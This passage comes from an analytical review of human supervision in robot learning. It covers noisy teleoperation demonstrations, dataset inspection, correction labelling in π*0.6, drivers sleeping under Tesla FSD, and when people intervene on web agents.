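In one of them, a two-armed robot moved a block with its right arm, then with its left. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, and in three of the sets replaced some clean demonstrations with ones containing pauses and detours. The wrist travelled a third further in these than in the clean ones. The table also shows jerk, which measures how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes.

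| Share with detours | Wrist path, demonstrations | Wrist path, policy | Jerk, demonstrations | Jerk, policy | Policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 3.29 | 3.23 | 25.3 s |
| 20% | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 3.82 | 3.28 | 28.6 s |
| 50% | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 4.73 | 3.98 | 29.5 s |
| 80% | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 5.46 | 4.21 | 32.6 s |

From the first row to the last, the average path grew by 21.5 centimetres in the demonstrations and by 19.4 in the policy, so the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerk. Removing shaky movements from the data would therefore leave in the extra distance, the fault that the policy copies most closely.

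The 90% figure comes from one task and one policy model, so it is not a general constant, and the team concedes that some of its experiments rest on a single training run. When only 20% of the demonstrations included detours, the policy's path grew by 3 centimetres and the demonstrations' by 5, a ratio closer to 60%. However, these figures are rounded to the centimetre, which is too coarse to show whether the ratio really differs from 90%.

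The team attributes such detours mostly to the equipment. An operator who sees the robot's movement late overshoots, waits and comes back. In a simulated test with a two-centimetre target, an extra delay of 200 milliseconds doubled the time operators needed, from about 13 to 26 seconds. A distracted operator who overshoots the same way would produce much the same data, and a policy would presumably copy those detours too.

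#### Good actions that a policy can't learn

Even an attentive operator who chooses correctly can produce poor data. In another experiment, a block lay outside the robot's field of view and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. Some operators stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it. Policies trained on their demonstrations chose the correct hand in 50% of 30 trials, no better than chance, because the camera images didn't show where the block was. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy trained on their demonstrations chose correctly every time. The same problem could affect corrections, since a supervisor standing beside a robot may react to something its cameras don't show.

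The records also show that teachers change over time, contrary to the claim that they don't. Six operators who worked continuously for five to seven weeks went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. A learner trained on both their first and last weeks would be combining data from rather different levels of performance, even for the same operator.

Within a session, people changed much faster. Operators worked for an average of 62 minutes with an ordinary screen before they reported discomfort, and 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset. The team excluded two of the nine headset sessions, which lasted three and eight minutes, as outliers. Including them lowers the headset average to about 16 minutes. A designer who plans hour-long headset sessions should expect inattention as well as discomfort, though the two aren't the same.

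### Inspectors and twelve kinds of fault

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMIND 2.0*, describe how they dealt with tired and distracted operators when they built a dataset of 310,000 demonstrations on six types of two-armed robot. Operators had to control two arms for long periods, and the researchers list fatigue, inconsistent habits and "momentary distraction" among the things that can lower quality. They put the operators on rotating shifts in a quiet room. They also inspected the results:

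1. At the end of each day, staff check a random sample of the recordings and report any problems to the operators' team.
2. Quality-control staff review the remaining videos, if necessary frame by frame, and note the time and nature of each fault.
3. They discard or correct the faulty recordings, or have operators collect them again.

The inspectors look for twelve kinds of fault. Three concern the equipment: corrupted data, camera problems and a shaking arm. The others are

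- touching something by accident
- bumping into an object before grasping it
- pushing aside an object that should stay still
- needing more than one attempt to grasp
- placing the object badly
- hesitant or jerky movement
- unnecessary detours
- moving too fast
- ending the recording incorrectly.

A lapse of attention, a lack of skill or a poor view could cause any of these nine. The inspectors record what went wrong in the movement, but nobody records where the operator was looking. The method also moves part of the attention problem to the inspectors, who have to watch a long series of mostly good videos for occasional faults. In the laboratory, people get worse at that kind of task over time.

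Some of the faults are also useful to a learner. A policy that misses its first grasp needs examples of a second attempt, and if every repeated grasp were removed, a policy trained only on these demonstrations would have no such examples.

#### Discarding data instead of modelling the person

Inspection deals with operator unreliability by removing recordings. It doesn't estimate the operator's reliability with a lapse rate or a rationality coefficient, so all recordings that pass count equally.

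Suppose an operator records 100 demonstrations in the first hour of a shift and 100 in the last. In the first hour, 4 have visible faults and 2 have faults too subtle for an inspector to notice. In the last hour, 20 have visible faults and 10 have subtle ones. After the inspector removes the visibly faulty demonstrations, 2 of the 96 remaining early ones are faulty (about 2%), compared with 10 of the 80 late ones (12.5%). A learner that receives only the inspected data has no basis for treating the two hours differently. A model of the operator could use the rise in visible faults as a sign that the remaining demonstrations from the last hour deserve less weight.

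Hou and colleagues' inspectors already note the time of every fault and look for recurring problems, which is the information such a model would need. They use the notes to filter the data and advise operators. This is sensible when new demonstrations are easy to collect, because it does not require an accurate model of the operator. It is less suitable for interventions, where a discarded correction may be the only example of how to recover from a rare failure.

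### Feedback after every attempt

Researchers at the engineering company Siemens gave operators written advice after each attempt, instead of waiting for an inspection at the end of the day (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026, *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*). The operators steered a humanoid robot with a headset that tracked their hands.

A vision-language model looks at the camera images every 2.5 seconds and estimates which part of the task the robot is doing and how much of it is complete. A separate program calculates four measures from the robot's data: how often a command was close to its limit, how jerky the movement was, how often the gripper opened and closed, and how much of the time the robot stood almost still. It converts each measure into a score φ between 0 and 1 and combines them:

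quality = 10 × Σ wφ / Σ w,

where w is the weight of each measure. A language model then uses the score, the progress estimates and the times of any problems to write the advice, such as to grasp an object nearer its edge so that the other hand has room to take it.

The measure closest to attention is whether the robot is standing still. But an operator can leave the robot motionless while reading a message or while working out the next grasp, and the program scores both the same.

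The researchers compared the system's verdicts with an expert's on 100 attempts, 28 of which had failed. The system flagged 26 attempts, 24 of which were real failures, and missed the other four failures. The expert took 15 seconds per attempt, while the system took 43, or about 20 if it started its analysis during the attempt.

A pilot study with three novices suggested that the advice helps. Each number in the table is for 30 attempts.

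| Operator | Task | Advice | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put an object in a box | Yes | 93% | 41.6 s |
| 3 | Put an object in a box | Yes | 80% | 49.2 s |
| 1 | Pass an object between hands | No | 67% | 45.4 s |
| 2 | Pass an object between hands | No | 53% | 71.8 s |
| 3 | Pass an object between hands | Yes | 87% | 51.0 s |

On the second task, the operator with advice succeeded most often but was slower than one of the two without it. Since only one operator had advice, the difference could easily be due to talent. An attempt counted as a success if it contained no more than three errors, and the researchers' plots of the operators' progress use errors that the system identified. The operators who got advice may therefore have learned partly to avoid what the system counts as errors. The researchers call the study exploratory and didn't test whether a policy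 trained on the demonstrations would be any better.

### Corrections that always count as good

Some recent systems grade the robot's own actions but exempt the person's. A prominent example is π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained it to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso with a method called RECAP:

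1. The robot attempts the task many times. During some attempts an expert watches and can take over, as in HG-DAgger.
2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A network learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. The program uses these predictions to calculate how much each action helped, which is its advantage.
5. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with an extra input that marks each one's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works alone, this input is always "positive".

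Every step costs 1, so the value V of a state is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage over the next N steps is

A = −N + V(state after N steps) − V(state now).

Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts that 110 remain. The advantage is −50 − 110 + 100 = −60, whereas steady progress would have given zero. If the robot made this movement on its own, the program would label it negative, provided that −60 is below the task's threshold. The same movement would be labeled positive if a person made it during a correction, because the program labels every correction positive, whatever its advantage.

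The 2025 paper says this rule assumes that "human experts always provide good corrective actions", which is almost word for word the fourth claim of the attentive-expert assumption. Later in the paper, Amin and colleagues write that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections, and that taking over disrupts the robot's work. In the conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) add that the program could calculate the label for corrections too, but that they deliberately chose the positive label, following DAgger.

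Teegavarapu and colleagues found that 30% of takeovers left the arm further from success, which suggests how often the rule might be wrong. Physical Intelligence's operators are probably more skilled, so the share of their takeovers that do this may be much lower, but the label would hide such corrections whatever the share.

#### How much the assumption matters

RECAP doesn't count an action as good just because the supervisor didn't intervene. If the arm with the plug drifts for two seconds before the supervisor takes over, the label for those forty steps depends on predicted progress, whether or not anyone was watching. This protects the policy from late takeovers better than Expert Intervention Learning does. The protection may be incomplete, because the network that predicts progress learns from how attempts ended. If a rescued attempt counts as a success, the network will learn to predict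 a short delay, rather than a failure, after a drift that people always correct.

Corrections are only part of the data. For box assembly, each round of training used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. In a T-shirt folding test, the robot learned only from its own attempts, and after two rounds it folded the shirts correctly 97% of the time under a strict standard. People still judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

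With the full method, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on the two hardest tasks, and about half as many attempts failed. It made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The rule for corrections evidently doesn't prevent good results, but the experiments don't show whether calculated labels would work better, because they don't compare the two. Amin and colleagues list the labelling of interventions among the choices that "may not be optimal" and need more study.

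*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), in which other developers adapt RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, also gives corrections a positive label regardless of their estimated advantage.

### Drivers asleep at the wheel

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers the car, changes lanes and obeys traffic signals, but the driver has to watch and take over if needed. In September 2026, the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary to ask what the government would do about drivers who sleep while Tesla's systems are on. According to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026), the letter cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road-safety regulator, had evaluated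 how well the car's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera.

The car is supposed to detect inattention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the wheel and, increasingly, by tracking the driver's eyes with a cabin camera (Electrek, 2026). Repeated warnings lead to "strikes", and enough strikes suspend FSD for a week. According to Carscoops, the system can also stop the car if the driver seems unresponsive.

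Some owners defeat these checks. They used to hang a weight on the wheel, and one popular clip shows a folded $20 bill over the camera. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, mentions sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of the driver. This matters to anyone who wants to use gaze to decide how much a supervisor's silence means, because nobody in the gaze studies had a reason to cheat. A program that accepted a photograph as an attentive driver would treat hours of sleep as approval, with more confidence than if it had no camera.

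Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter, but it has said that FSD and its simpler Autopilot require "fully attentive" drivers. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* quotes Tesla as saying the two systems "are not autonomous driving systems". The letter also objects to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". NHTSA raised a similar concern in written questions to Tesla, because the owner's manuals tell drivers to stay attentive at all times. Drivers who follow such a prompt will rely more on the system when they are too drowsy to supervise it well.

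One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". This fits the laboratory finding that people stop checking a machine that has caused no problems, although it is one person's explanation.

The videos show that some supervisors stop supervising entirely, for long enough that someone else can film them. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many drivers slept without being filmed or how many hours of attentive driving were never posted. Some clips may be staged, and in at least one it is unclear whether FSD or Autopilot was on. The reports also don't establish that Tesla trains its software on drivers' takeovers, so they are evidence about attention but not about its effect on a learner.

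### When users of web agents step in

People also supervise software agents that work in a browser. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to each complete 20 tasks with an agent that used a language model to click and type. Ten tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. They could pause the agent or take over at any step.

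On the set tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person 1.6. On the tasks people had chosen themselves, the figures were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what these averages imply.)

For each person, the researchers calculated how often they stepped in, how much they then did, how late in the task this happened and how often they handed control back. An algorithm sorted the participants into four groups:

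| Group | When they stepped in | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | Usually finished the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Did a lot, then sometimes handed back |
| Hands-off | Almost never | Let the agent finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Made a short correction and handed back |

The researchers set the number of groups at four in advance, so the algorithm would have returned four groups whatever the data looked like. With 20 people, the groups average only five members. The differences between individuals are better supported than the boundaries between groups, and they are large enough that a learner shouldn't apply one tolerance to everyone.

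People stepped in to correct errors, to get the agent out of a loop and to operate menus it couldn't handle, but also because their own instructions had been incomplete. Someone who had asked for toothpaste might not realise they cared about the brand until the agent picked the wrong one. RLIF would then penalise the agent's last step, even though the agent had followed the instruction. Because an earlier attempt had failed, some people stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong.

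#### Predicting the next intervention

The researchers then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the person would intervene. They left out the hands-off group because its members never did. This makes sense for predicting interventions, but these people's inaction is the hardest to interpret. They may have been satisfied, willing to accept a mediocre result, or looking at another window. The study recorded their actions and the web pages, which aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

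The best model was right at 85.3% of steps, as was a rule that always predicted no intervention. The F1 score is a fairer measure, because it combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that were predicted. The best model scored 0.30, and a rule that always predicted an intervention scored 0.26. The paper's headline improvement of 61 to 63 percentage points compares the trained models with untrained versions that were right at 18% to 24% of steps, far below the no-intervention rule.

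The trained model scored 0.30 on a measure of timing that penalises early false alarms, twice the 0.15 scored by the rule that always predicted an intervention. However, Claude 4 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 0.29 without training on these data.

Finally, the researchers built a version of the agent that asked for help only when a trained model predicted that the person would step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated the earlier agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and those four had volunteered to come back, so part of the difference may come from who took part. The ratings measure how useful people found the agent, and they could rise even if people missed more of its mistakes.
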